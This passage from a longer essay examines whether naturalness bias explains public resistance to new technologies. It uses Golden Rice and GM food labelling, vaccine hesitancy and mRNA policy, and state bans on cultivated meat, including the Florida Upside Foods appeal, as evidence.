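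Few European shoppers see such a label, because retailers began removing modified ingredients in the late 1990s. In the French buying experiment described earlier, 65% of people were willing to buy modified food, at least at a discount, yet French supermarkets sell very little of it. A supermarket that drops modified ingredients keeps shoppers like the other 35%, who refuse them, as well as those who don't mind, provided the replacements cost little more. A determined minority can therefore limit what everyone else can buy, even without a ban.

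European shops exclude modified food mainly when it would have to carry a label. European farm animals eat large amounts of imported modified soya, but the law requires no such label on their meat, milk and eggs, and shoppers buy these products with little protest.

Who benefits also matters. The first modified crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but gave shoppers no obvious benefit. Patients who need insulin, by contrast, benefit directly from genetic engineering, and engineered insulin met little resistance. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, a 2015 review, notes that many consumers worry about patents, small farmers and global inequality. A person could hold these objections to how the industry works without caring whether food is natural.

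European consumer opposition has influenced African countries, according to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, a review of the crops' relevance to Africa. Europeans with plenty to eat lose little by refusing a modified crop, while a farmer in a poorer country might lose much more.

### Golden Rice

The human body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce in their leaves but not in the part of the grain that people eat. Children who eat little besides rice can become deficient in vitamin A, and the deficiency can blind or kill them. In the 1990s Ingo Potrykus of ETH Zurich and Peter Beyer of the University of Freiburg set out to engineer a rice with beta-carotene in the grain. ETH Zurich, a European Commission research programme and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the work, according to The American Spectator, an opinion magazine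 that supports the rice.

Potrykus, Beyer and their colleagues reported the first version of golden rice in 2000. It contained less than 2 micrograms of carotenoids, the group of pigments that includes beta-carotene, per gram of rice. In 2005 scientists at the seed company Syngenta reported a version with up to 37 micrograms.

Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States cleared Golden Rice in 2018, and the Philippine Bureau of Plant Industry did so in 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety.

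MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, went to court to stop Golden Rice. In April 2023 the Philippine Supreme Court granted its petition for a writ of kalikasan, which *Agri dep’t urged to take cue from SC ruling* describes as a remedy protecting the constitutional right to "a balanced and healthful ecology". The Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reported that in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and for Bt eggplant, an aubergine that resists an insect pest. Farmers had been allowed to grow the rice for less than three years.

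The appeals court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects on the environment, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). No experiment can give full certainty about any new crop, whatever method its breeders used, so a court that demands it can stop a crop without finding that it does harm.

PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, as Arcalas reported in *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged* (2024). In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case, and the appeals ruling remained in force. The court had reversed itself on such crops before. In August 2016 it overturned its decision of eight months earlier to stop the testing, growing and import of engineered products, according to *USDA GAIN Releases Philippine Biotechnology Update* (2016) from ISAAA, a non-profit organisation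 that promotes crop biotechnology.

Other engineered crops have done better in the Philippines. The Manila Bulletin reports that farmers there were growing 741,000 hectares of modified maize by February 2025, up from about 11,000 hectares more than two decades earlier. In ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), an agricultural economist says insect-resistant maize raises farm productivity by 30% on average, although the seed costs about twice as much. Farmers can see that benefit in their own fields, whereas Golden Rice would mainly benefit children with a deficiency that their parents may not notice.

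In April 2026 the government also approved a modified rice with extra iron and zinc, which could meet 30% to 50% of the estimated needs of young children and of pregnant or breastfeeding women. MASIPAG wants the government to suspend it. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), the group objects that regulators assess risks poorly and that seeds owned by corporations could trap small farmers in debt. It also argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which a new kind of rice will not fix. The complaint about corporations is weaker for this rice because it was developed by PhilRice and the International Rice Research Institute, a non-profit research centre.

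MASIPAG's arguments are mostly about safety, power and poverty, and hardly mention whether rice is natural. Golden Rice is therefore strong evidence that organised opposition can stop a product after regulators have approved it, but much weaker evidence that people opposed it because they dislike unnatural food. Ordinary Filipinos might well buy the rice. In ISAAA's summary of a survey of 333 Filipino adults, *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), access to reliable information and confidence that the rice would be available best predicted willingness to eat it. The respondents' answers remain hypothetical while the ban lasts.

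### The cost of delay

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the lack of Golden Rice had caused the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India over a decade.

Wesseler and Zilberman also asked how large the costs of approval must have seemed to the Indian government to justify waiting. A government has some reason to delay approving a crop if approval is hard to undo and it expects to learn more. It should therefore approve only when the expected benefits exceed the perceived costs by a margin that covers the value of waiting. They estimated the benefits and worked backwards to the perceived costs, which had to be at least $199 million a year for India's delay to make sense. In a country of about 1.2 billion people, that is roughly 17 cents per person a year.

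Their estimate of the health benefit is fairly cautious. In 2006, Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated that vitamin A deficiency cost India 2.3 million years of healthy life annually, and that Golden Rice could prevent between 9% and 59% of that loss. A loss of 140,000 years is about 6% of the total, which is below the low end of that range.

The assumption that Golden Rice was ready in the early 2000s is much more doubtful. The first version had little beta-carotene, and breeders still had to cross the later one into varieties that local farmers would want to grow. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute said its test plants yielded less than comparable local varieties. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study agriculture and development, argued in *Disembedding grain* (2016) that such problems explained the delay better than activism did. If no good variety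 could have been ready before 2012, opponents caused almost none of the loss in the preceding decade.

The $199 million figure has a similar weakness. Wesseler and Zilberman inferred it from the fact that India had not approved the rice, so it includes the effect of anything else that delayed approval, such as poor yields or slow officials. It is closer to an upper limit on how much of the delay opposition could explain, though they treat it as a measure of the opposition's power.

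Opponents may also have caused some of the technical delay. Protesters destroyed a Philippine test plot in 2013. Regulators approve each gene insertion separately, so when plants with the developers' first choice yielded poorly, switching to another meant repeating years of work. Nobody has shown convincingly how much each of these factors contributed to the delay.

A full estimate would also have to subtract what vitamin capsules, fortified foods and better diets could have achieved in the same years. The harm from the Philippine ban is easier to attribute, because the government had approved a finished variety and a court stopped it. But the size of that harm still depends on how many farmers would have grown the rice and how many children with a vitamin deficiency would have eaten it.

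### New rules for gene editing and labels

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited crops fall under the same strict law as older modified crops. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on looser rules for what the EU calls new genomic techniques.

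The agreement treats an edited plant much like a conventional one if its changes could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. Food from such a plant needs no label, but the plant's seed does. Plants with more complex changes, and plants that tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides, stay under the older rules on authorisation and labelling. Member states can still ban the cultivation of these plants. The new rules are to apply two years after they enter into force.

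This division roughly matches Rozin's finding that inserting a gene from another species makes an organism seem especially unnatural. But his participants also cared more about how something was made than about what it contained, so some shoppers may object to an edited tomato even if breeders could have produced the same one by crossing plants. Without a label, these shoppers won't know which tomatoes were edited.

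American rules are moving the other way for older kinds of modification. A 2016 federal law requires companies to disclose "bioengineered" ingredients, but the Department of Agriculture exempted highly refined ones such as maize oil and sugar. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled against that exemption, as Zimmerman reports in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* (2026). Companies also may not rely on QR codes alone to inform shoppers. The department asked to delay rewriting its standard until 2029, but the court refused and it must finish before 2028.

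Sugar from a genetically engineered beet is chemically the same as any other sugar, so a label identifying it as engineered would describe only how producers made it. Many Americans have eaten such ingredients for decades and may soon see them labeled for the first time. Manufacturers will have to either print the label or change their recipes, and in Europe most changed their recipes.

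## Vaccines: naturalness, fear of acting, and distrust

Amodei compares people who opt out of AI's benefits to the anti-vaccine movement. The comparison is a good one for naturalness bias only if people refuse vaccines because vaccines seem unnatural. As with Golden Rice, many opponents have other reasons. Some parents are more afraid of harming a child by vaccinating than of the disease. Others object to what goes into the body, or to officials telling them what to do. Some distrust the institutions that test and recommend vaccines.

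A parent can have several of these reasons at once, and a remark like "I don't want those chemicals in my child" fits most of them. But the reasons call for different responses, and most would apply no matter how natural the vaccine was.

### Four reasons to refuse

Ji and colleagues tested naturalness bias on vaccines as well as drugs. They asked 359 American and 322 Chinese adults to imagine a virus that causes a painful rash and to rate two vaccines on a scale from 1 to 9. The vaccines had identical records of safety and effectiveness, but one had mostly natural ingredients and the other mostly synthetic ones.

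| Rating | Natural vaccine | Synthetic vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Americans: likelihood of taking it | 7.27 | 4.65 |
| Americans: safety | 7.22 | 6.22 |
| Chinese: likelihood of taking it | 7.80 | 4.29 |
| Chinese: safety | 7.51 | 4.85 |

The American gap of 2.62 points in willingness is more than three times the gap for drugs when each person saw only one drug. The preference for natural products tends to be stronger when they prevent illness than when they cure it, but these participants also saw both vaccines side by side, which probably exaggerates the gap. Parents at a clinic aren't offered two such vaccines to choose from, and the natural way to become immune to measles is to catch it.

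Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm that results from doing nothing. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an experiment the pair published in 1990. Participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would kill some children itself. They then gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

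A parent who only wants the child to survive should accept any vaccine death rate below the flu's 10 in 10,000. Most participants set limits well below 9, averaging about 5, and some would accept no risk at all. A vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000 would save a net 4 children in every 10,000, yet someone with a limit of 5 would refuse it. Naturalness does not explain this refusal, because as far as the participants knew, deaths from the vaccine were no more or less natural than deaths from the flu.

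Baron and Ritov think that people may count deaths from the vaccine as a loss and the lives it saves as a gain, and give losses more weight. The bias shrank sharply when they said that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. But this explanation does not cover people who accept no risk, unless they give the lives saved no weight. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (2012) add that people are even more reluctant when the deaths would fall on a "risk group", although no test can show who belongs to it and the overall risk is the same.

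Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argue that such studies had not convincingly shown a general reluctance to vaccinate. The studies' invented numbers are also far from real ones. A parent who thinks a death from a vaccine is twice as bad as a death from disease should still accept a vaccine that is a thousand times safer than the disease. Omission bias alone can therefore hardly explain refusal of the measles vaccine, except among people who accept no risk. Other parents who refuse it must also overestimate its danger or assume that their child will never be exposed to the virus.

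People can worry about bodily purity even when their beliefs about a vaccine's risks are accurate. A father may agree that a vaccine is safe and effective but feel that injecting it would defile his son. This resembles naturalness bias, but he might be just as disturbed by an ingredient from an animal, even though it is natural. Other people object because they value their liberty. A mother who had planned to vaccinate her daughter may refuse because the school requires it. Making the vaccine more natural would not change her mind, because she objects only to the requirement.

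Finally, someone may distrust the institutions involved. Suppose a woman would gladly take a vaccine if she believed the manufacturer's trial results, but she thinks the company hid deaths and the regulator helped. Another excellent trial from the same company would give her no new reason to take it. Her distrust is not necessarily a bias, since some companies and agencies have misled the public. It is a mistake only if these institutions are more reliable than she thinks.

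### How much each reason matters

Much of the evidence about vaccines comes from hypothetical choices. In *Do Decision Biases Predict Bad Decisions?*, DiBonaventura and Chapman (2008) studied a real one. They used a questionnaire to measure the biases of 270 university staff, and asked whether they had accepted a free flu vaccine at work. Ji and colleagues say that people who preferred natural drugs were less likely to have had the vaccine. They also cite a 2022 study by Meier, Dillard and Lappas on intentions to get a coronavirus vaccine as evidence that people with this preference think worse of vaccines.

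There is similar evidence for omission bias. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues mailed surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Baron and Ritov report that mothers' resistance to the vaccine correlated with the bias. These subscribers had probably thought about vaccines far more than most parents, so the link may be weaker or stronger among other parents.

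*Association of moral values with vaccine hesitancy* (Amin and colleagues, 2017) compared the moral values of American parents. Compared with the least hesitant parents, those who were highly hesitant about vaccines had 2.15 times the odds of strongly emphasising purity and 2.19 times the odds of strongly emphasising liberty. Moderately hesitant parents had 2.08 times the odds of strongly emphasising purity. The groups did not differ reliably in how much they cared about fairness or preventing harm. Health campaigns usually appeal to these last two values, so their messages may do little to persuade hesitant parents.

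The widest comparison, *The psychological roots of anti-vaccination attitudes* (Hornsey, Harris and Fielding, 2018), covers 5,323 people in 24 countries. Belief in conspiracy theories was the strongest of the predictors measured, followed in order by a tendency to resist pressure from others, disgust at blood and needles, and an individualistic or hierarchical view of society. Education and other demographic differences explained almost nothing. The conspiracy theories concerned events such as the deaths of John F. Kennedy and Princess Diana, so the questions about them were not simply a second measure of dislike of vaccines. The study did not measure naturalness bias, so we cannot tell where it would rank.

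A survey of health students and faculty in Qatar, *Attitudes and Intentions toward COVID-19 Vaccination among Health Professions Students and Faculty*, comes closer to a direct comparison. Each extra point on a scale of mistrust in vaccines' benefits multiplied the odds of refusing a Covid-19 vaccine by 2.34, while each extra point of preference for natural immunity multiplied them by 1.43. If 20% of some group would refuse, one more point of mistrust would raise that to about 37%, and one more point of preference for natural immunity to about 26%. The comparison slightly favors mistrust as the stronger predictor, because doubting that a vaccine works is almost the same thing as not wanting it.

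*Psychological Determinants of COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance among Healthcare Workers in Kuwait* covers 1,019 people, of whom 29% thought that humans had made the virus. Only 67.3% of that group intended to get vaccinated, compared with 91.6% of those who thought the virus was natural. An artificial virus ought to be at least as frightening as a natural one, so distrust is a more likely explanation than naturalness bias. People who suspect that scientists made the virus may well distrust those who made the vaccine.

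All of these results are correlations. A person may refuse a vaccine because she likes natural things, or she may have refused it first and picked up a belief in natural immunity from other refusers. Distrust of science could also produce both the refusal and the preference for natural things. Researchers can adjust for distrust statistically, but questionnaires measure it imperfectly, and whatever they miss may show up as an effect of naturalness. To show that naturalness itself matters, an experimenter has to change only how natural the vaccine seems. Ji and colleagues did this, but their participants made hypothetical choices.

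Together, the studies suggest that naturalness bias contributes to vaccine refusal, but general suspicion probably matters more. A coronavirus vaccine designed by AI would therefore meet much resistance simply because it is a vaccine, and not all opposition to it should be counted as aversion to AI.

### Why a small minority matters

If 7% of patients refuse a cholesterol drug, the harm falls mostly on them, and the other 93% still get its full benefit. With a very contagious disease, a vaccine refusal rate of 7% can be enough to let outbreaks spread.

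R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune and people mix at random, one case infects R0 × (1 − *p*) others on average. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, which happens once *p* exceeds the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0.

For measles, R0 is about 15, so the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/15, or about 93%. Two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine are 97% effective, so about 96% of people (93.3% / 0.97) need to be vaccinated. Fewer than 4% can go unvaccinated, including babies and people with medical reasons as well as refusers. Seasonal flu has an R0 of roughly 1.3 and a threshold of 23%, so a few refusers make much less difference.

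People do not mix at random, and refusers often live near each other. If 20% of the pupils at a school were unvaccinated, about 78% would be immune, and one measles case could infect more than three others, even in a state that easily meets its target. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) therefore says that stopping measles takes 95% coverage with two doses in every community, not just on average.

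High coverage can also weaken the motive to vaccinate. Where measles is rare, a parent may never see a case, and a very small risk from the vaccine can look larger than the risk from the disease. That may even be true for her own child as long as everyone else vaccinates, but each parent who declines the vaccine for this reason makes measles more likely to spread.

### Measles returns to the United States

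MMR coverage among American kindergartners fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26, below the 95% threshold. The share without full documented vaccination rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.6%. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions* (2026) reports that all but 11 states are now below 95%. The share of children with medical exemptions has not grown since 2019–20, so religious and personal exemptions account for the whole increase in exemptions.

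Refusal is only one cause, though. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024), a page updated in August 2026, reports about 280,000 kindergartners without documentation of full MMR vaccination and about 155,000 with an exemption from at least one vaccine. So at least 125,000 of the 280,000 have no exemption. Some of their parents may be refusing without filing for an exemption, and others may have missed an appointment or lost a record.

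By December 3, 2026, the United States had 6,943 confirmed measles cases for the year, more than in any year since 1991 and three times the 2025 total. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) gives 775 hospital admissions, with about 97% of cases in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown. The CDC lists 12 deaths, but Parkinson's *Measles Update* (2026) notes that state health departments count at least 15. These include Wisconsin's first death from congenital measles, which a baby catches before birth and so before it can be vaccinated.

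On November 17, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew the United States' measles elimination status, which it had held since 2000. A country loses this status when one strain spreads continuously for at least 12 months. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reports that Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs at the same time, and Canada had lost its status a year earlier. Since other countries share the problem, American politics cannot be the whole explanation.

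It may still be making the problem worse. In January, when the loss of status already looked likely, the CDC's principal deputy director, Ralph Abraham, called it the "cost of doing business" and emphasised "personal freedom", according to CIDRAP's *US measles cases soar to 588 so far this year* (2026). His appeal to personal freedom is the liberty objection, and he is a senior official of the agency that recommends the vaccine.

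### How doubts about mRNA vaccines became policy

A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine carries genetic instructions that a person's cells follow to make a viral protein. The immune system learns to recognise the protein, and the instructions soon break down without changing the person's DNA. *How does collectivism help deal with perceived vaccine artificiality?*, a study of young European adults, defines artificiality by a vaccine's origin and how it works in the body. An mRNA vaccine may seem more artificial in its origin than in how it works, because scientists engineer the instructions but cells read them with the same machinery they use to make their own proteins.

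In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services ended about $500 million in funding for 22 mRNA vaccine projects. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that the vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu, and that the money should go to safer and broader vaccines. He has also called the mRNA Covid-19 vaccines the "deadliest vaccines ever made". Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine* calls that statement false and his claim about poor protection incorrect.

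Kennedy's point about effectiveness has some basis. Protection against catching Covid-19 fades within months as the virus changes, although protection against severe illness lasts longer. The vaccines also cause heart inflammation in rare cases, mostly in young men. But their benefits far outweigh their harms. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated with a mathematical model that Covid-19 vaccines of all types prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year.

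Jay Bhattacharya, who directs the National Institutes of Health, gave a different reason in the Washington Post that August, arguing that mRNA vaccines had failed to earn the public's trust. The argument has some merit, because a vaccine that people will not take does little good in an emergency. But it means that some people's distrust would determine what is available to everyone, and an official who ends a programme because the public distrusts it may deepen that distrust.

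State legislators went further. In 2025 an Idaho bill proposed a ten-year moratorium on gene-based vaccines, and a Minnesota bill would have classed mRNA products as weapons of mass destruction. Montana's Republican-controlled House voted down a ban on giving mRNA vaccines to people. So a ban has supporters, but even a sympathetic legislature may refuse to pass one.

The clearest test of Kennedy's claim about flu was Moderna's trial of its mRNA flu vaccine, mFlusiva. *FDA Approves the First mRNA Flu Vaccine* (Park, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned more than 40,000 people over 50 to get either mFlusiva or an existing flu vaccine. Those who got mFlusiva were 27% less likely to catch flu. If 20 in every 1,000 people caught flu after an existing vaccine, about 15 would catch it after mFlusiva. Manufacturers can also make an mRNA vaccine in around six weeks, while growing a conventional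 one in eggs takes up to six months. The shorter production time lets them choose the strains later, with a better chance of matching the ones people catch.

In February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration refused to review mFlusiva. Its stated reason was that the trial had compared the vaccine with existing flu vaccines that did not reflect the "best-available standard of care". The agency had earlier suggested a comparison with high-dose vaccines for people over 65, and Moderna said it had supplied those data. Days later, after meeting with the company, the agency reversed its decision. Moderna agreed to run another study in older people, and a panel of FDA advisers later supported the vaccine unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*.

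The FDA approved mFlusiva on August 5, 2026, for people aged 50 and over. The refusal lasted only days, so it probably delayed the vaccine very little. The effect on future vaccines could be larger, because a company that expects trouble from regulators may never start a project. Before the approval, Lupkin (2026) wrote in *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot* that the biotech industry was watching the decision closely.

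Jeff Coller, an RNA biologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Live Science that he did not see the approval as a change in the administration's stance. The government had already rebuilt its main vaccine advisory committee with members including outspoken opponents of mRNA vaccines. A federal court has since blocked some of Kennedy's changes to vaccine policy, but the dispute has left the usual process for recommending vaccines in disarray. Williams (2026) reports in *FDA approves first mRNA flu vaccine* that the CDC had not recommended mFlusiva by September 25. Most private insurers have to cover a vaccine without charge only if the CDC recommends it, so some people may have to pay for mFlusiva themselves.

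## Cultivated meat: how distaste became law

In 2025, Montana's House voted down a ban on mRNA vaccines, but the state banned cultivated meat. Companies grow this meat from animal cells in a vessel, without raising and slaughtering an animal. Eight American states and Italy have now banned it, although very few people there had ever had the chance to eat it.

### How companies make it and where they sell it

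Upside Foods, a Californian company, keeps a bank of embryonic chicken cells. It grows some of them in a vessel called a cultivator, on the nutrients they would get inside a bird, and forms the result into something like a chicken breast. Andrew Brasher, a federal appeals judge, describes the process in his opinion on Florida's ban on cultivated meat, *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (2026). Upside's founder, Uma Valeti, testified that the product looks, cooks and tastes like an ordinary boneless chicken cutlet.

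In November 2022 the Food and Drug Administration told Upside that it had no questions about the company's safety evidence. The Department of Agriculture approved the label and began inspecting the factory in June 2023. These dates come from *Florida Cultivated Meat Ban*, a page by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that represents Upside. According to the page, Upside has sold its chicken in restaurants and served it at tastings but has not yet sold it in stores.

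In 2020, Singapore became the first country to approve cultivated meat, and a butcher there has sold a version to take home since 2024. Australia approved a cultivated quail from the Sydney company Vow in June 2025.

### Why people call it unnatural

Most people know little about cultivated meat. In *How Do Consumers Perceive Cultured Meat in Croatia, Greece, and Spain?*, 47% of respondents had never heard the term and only 12% said they knew what it meant. The words that stood out in their descriptions included "artificial", "laboratory-made" and "unnatural". Although 60% thought it was kind to animals, only 16% thought of it as tasty.

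Their wording fits Rozin's finding that people judge naturalness more by how something is made than by what it contains. Upside's chicken is made of chicken cells, and it is strange mostly because of where those cells grew.

In 2018 Michael Siegrist, Bernadette Sütterlin and Christina Hartmann published two experiments in *Perceived naturalness and evoked disgust influence acceptance of cultured meat*. Participants' acceptance of cultured meat was low, which the researchers attributed to its seeming unnatural. Information about its production and benefits made participants more favourable to ordinary meat. Perhaps it made them think about the process, which was the part they disliked.

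The word "unnatural" can cover different objections. *Cultured Meat and Australia's Generation Z* reports a 2020 survey of young people in Sydney, in which 163 of 227 respondents expressed unease. One said the thought of the meat made them feel sick, which may not be an instrumental objection. Another would not eat it because it was "full of chemicals". That objection is instrumental, and a laboratory could check it by testing what the meat contains.

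Several studies link disgust to rejection of cultivated meat, but not all studies do. *Acceptance of Cultured Meat in Germany* cites work by Siegrist and Hartmann in which people who are easily disgusted by food were less willing to accept cultivated meat, and a study of German children and adolescents that found no such effect. *Alternative Proteins on the Polish Plate*, a 2026 review, found low to moderate acceptance in five Polish surveys. The main barriers included worries about safety, unnaturalness and a lack of knowledge, but strong sceptics were a minority wherever researchers counted them.

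Even mild distaste may be enough to stop people buying cultivated meat. Most people chose synthetic drugs once the drugs were clearly better, but cultivated chicken is at best about as good to eat as ordinary chicken, and its main benefits go to animals and the environment. A shopper who doesn't mind slaughter gains nothing by overcoming her distaste unless the product is cheaper. People who do mind are also hard to sell to. In the survey of Croatia, Greece and Spain, those who ate no meat were more likely to call the product healthy and tasty, but 29% less likely to try it.

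### Bootleggers and Baptists

A person who finds cultivated meat disgusting can choose not to buy it. A ban requires somebody to write a bill and persuade a legislature to pass it, and most people who dislike a food don't care enough to do either.

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes how such laws often come about. His example was American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups could support the same law without liking each other or even meeting. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to support it, and the bootleggers had money at stake, which gave them a reason to pay for lobbying year after year.

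On this theory, moral objectors to cultivated meat supply the public reason for a ban, while livestock farmers supply money and organisation. A comparison with genetically modified food suggests that the farmers matter a good deal. According to *Cultured meat in the European Union*, several studies have found that cultivated meat provokes less disgust than genetically modified food. Yet no American state has banned the sale of genetically modified food, which American farmers grow in huge quantities. If disgust were enough to produce a ban, states would have been more likely to ban genetically modified food than cultivated meat.

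### The state bans

Florida was the first state to ban cultivated meat, and South Dakota became the eighth, as Green Queen's *South Dakota Becomes Eighth US State to Ban Cultivated Meat* reports.

| State | Became law | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | May 2024 | No end date |
| Alabama | May 2024 | No end date |
| Mississippi | March 2025 | No end date |
| Montana | May 2025 | No end date |
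| Indiana | May 2025 | Two years, to June 2027 |
| Nebraska | May 2025 | No end date |
| Texas | June 2025 | Two years, to September 2027 |
| South Dakota | March 2026 | Five years, to June 2031 |

In Florida, selling cultivated meat is a crime punishable by up to 60 days in jail. The state can also revoke a restaurant's permit and fine it up to $5,000 per violation. South Dakota's maximum penalty is 30 days in jail and a $500 fine, according to Western Livestock Journal's *SD governor signs lab-grown meat moratorium*.

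Florida's officials gave both reasons that Yandle's theory predicts. When Governor Ron DeSantis signed the ban, he said Florida was fighting "the global elite's plan to force the world to eat" bugs and meat from a petri dish. He also promised to "save our beef", the words on the front of his podium. Wilton Simpson, the state's agriculture commissioner and a farm owner, said the law would protect farmers. In WUSF's *Federal appeals court upholds Florida’s ban on lab-grown meat* (2026), Simpson calls the product "Frankenmeat" and says nobody has proved it safe enough.

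Florida's politicians advertised the benefit to ranchers on a sign, unlike Yandle's bootleggers, who kept quiet about what they stood to gain. The politicians evidently expected voters to approve of protecting ranchers. Although "Frankenmeat" is an appeal to naturalness, DeSantis complained that powerful people were forcing a food on everyone else. Nobody was requiring Floridians to eat cultivated meat, but his complaint otherwise resembles the objection of the mother who refuses a vaccine because the school requires it.

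There is less evidence about who paid for and organised the campaign. The Institute for Justice says cattle interests lobbied intensely for the Florida ban, but it is arguing Upside's side of a lawsuit. Food Safety News' *Another state bans lab grown meat* (2025) reports that a South Dakota legislator credited a lobbying group, The Beef Initiative, with testifying for a 2025 law on cultivated meat. That law limited state funding but did not ban sales.

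Some of the supposed bootleggers opposed the bans. DTN's *Florida Lab-Meat Ban Case Continues* (2025) reports that the Nebraska Farm Bureau wanted the state to require labels instead. *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading* (Scott-Reid, 2025) describes ranchers who spoke out against the bans as unlikely allies of the cultivated meat industry. Tyson and Cargill, two of America's largest meat companies, had invested in Upside. Nebraska passed its ban anyway. Its governor, Jim Pillen, had already stopped state agencies from buying cultivated meat, and his family owns a large pig-farming business.

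Whether people want a label or a ban is some evidence of their motives. A label is enough for a shopper who finds cultivated meat disgusting, because she can then avoid it. A rancher who thinks customers will prefer real beef should also be content with a label, and may like having one. Only someone who wants to stop other people from eating the meat, or who fears that they would buy it, gains more from a ban. Arizona chose labels in June 2026, when its Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, signed a law named after a rancher that requires packages to disclose that the meat came from cultivated cells (Giddens 2026, *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'*).

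In February 2026, South Dakota's governor, Larry Rhoden, vetoed a permanent ban on cultivated meat despite his own distaste for it. "You won't catch me eating these products", he wrote to legislators, but he said it was against the state's values to ban products "just because we don't like them". Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium* quotes the letter. About a month after the veto, Rhoden signed a five-year moratorium as a compromise, which prevents companies from selling cultivated meat in the state until 2031, as the ban would have.

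Yandle's theory therefore fits Florida fairly well. It fits Nebraska less well, because the state's main farm organisation preferred a milder law and politicians seem to have gone further than the industry asked. Public distaste probably helped in both states by making a ban easy to pass. Hardly anyone was buying the meat, so few voters would miss it, and no company was making it in Florida. A ban on something voters already use every week would be much harder to pass.

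### The Florida case

Upside sued Florida in August 2024. Its main argument was preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. The Poultry Products Inspection Act of 1957 sets national standards for poultry and bars states from adding their own rules on the "premises, facilities and operations" of federally inspected plants or their own "ingredient requirements" for what those plants produce.

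Upside said that Florida had broken both prohibitions. It considered the ban a rule about its operations, because the ban targets a way of making chicken and could lead the company's facilities to close. It also considered the ban a rule about ingredients, because the ban excludes any poultry product that contains cultivated cells.

On March 23, 2026, three judges of the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals unanimously rejected both arguments. Brasher wrote that the rule on facilities covers only state laws that directly affect what happens at a plant. Almost any law that reduces a company's sales will eventually affect its factories, so a broader reading would leave states with almost no power over poultry, although the act explicitly leaves them some. Florida's law stops Upside from making or selling the product in Florida, but does not tell the company how to run its plant in California.

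Brasher relied on the ordinary meaning of "ingredient". A recipe for fried chicken lists chicken, flour and milk, but never "chicken cells". Florida had banned a whole product, which other appeals courts had already let states do. Two had upheld bans on horsemeat, and a third had upheld California's ban on foie gras from force-fed birds.

Upside's best precedent was a 2012 Supreme Court decision, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which struck down a California law about pigs that cannot walk. California had allowed the sale of pork but regulated how slaughterhouses treated those pigs. Brasher contrasted this with Florida's law, which bans the end product without regulating how it is made.

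Oddly, the distinction means that a state risks having its law struck down if it tells Upside what material to use for its cultivator, but not, at least under this act, if it bans cultivated chicken altogether. Federal approval determines how Upside must make and label its chicken, but not which states allow its sale. The law firm blog Regulatory Oversight warns that companies could face different rules in different states. The ruling interprets one law about poultry, however, so it does not settle whether a state could ban a drug that the FDA has approved.

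Upside had asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped Florida from enforcing the ban while the case continued, so the appeals court decided only that the company was unlikely to win on preemption. The district court had already dismissed the preemption claims in April 2025. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell Cultured Meat* treats that dismissal as final, but Brasher's opinion describes it as an order the district court can still revise.

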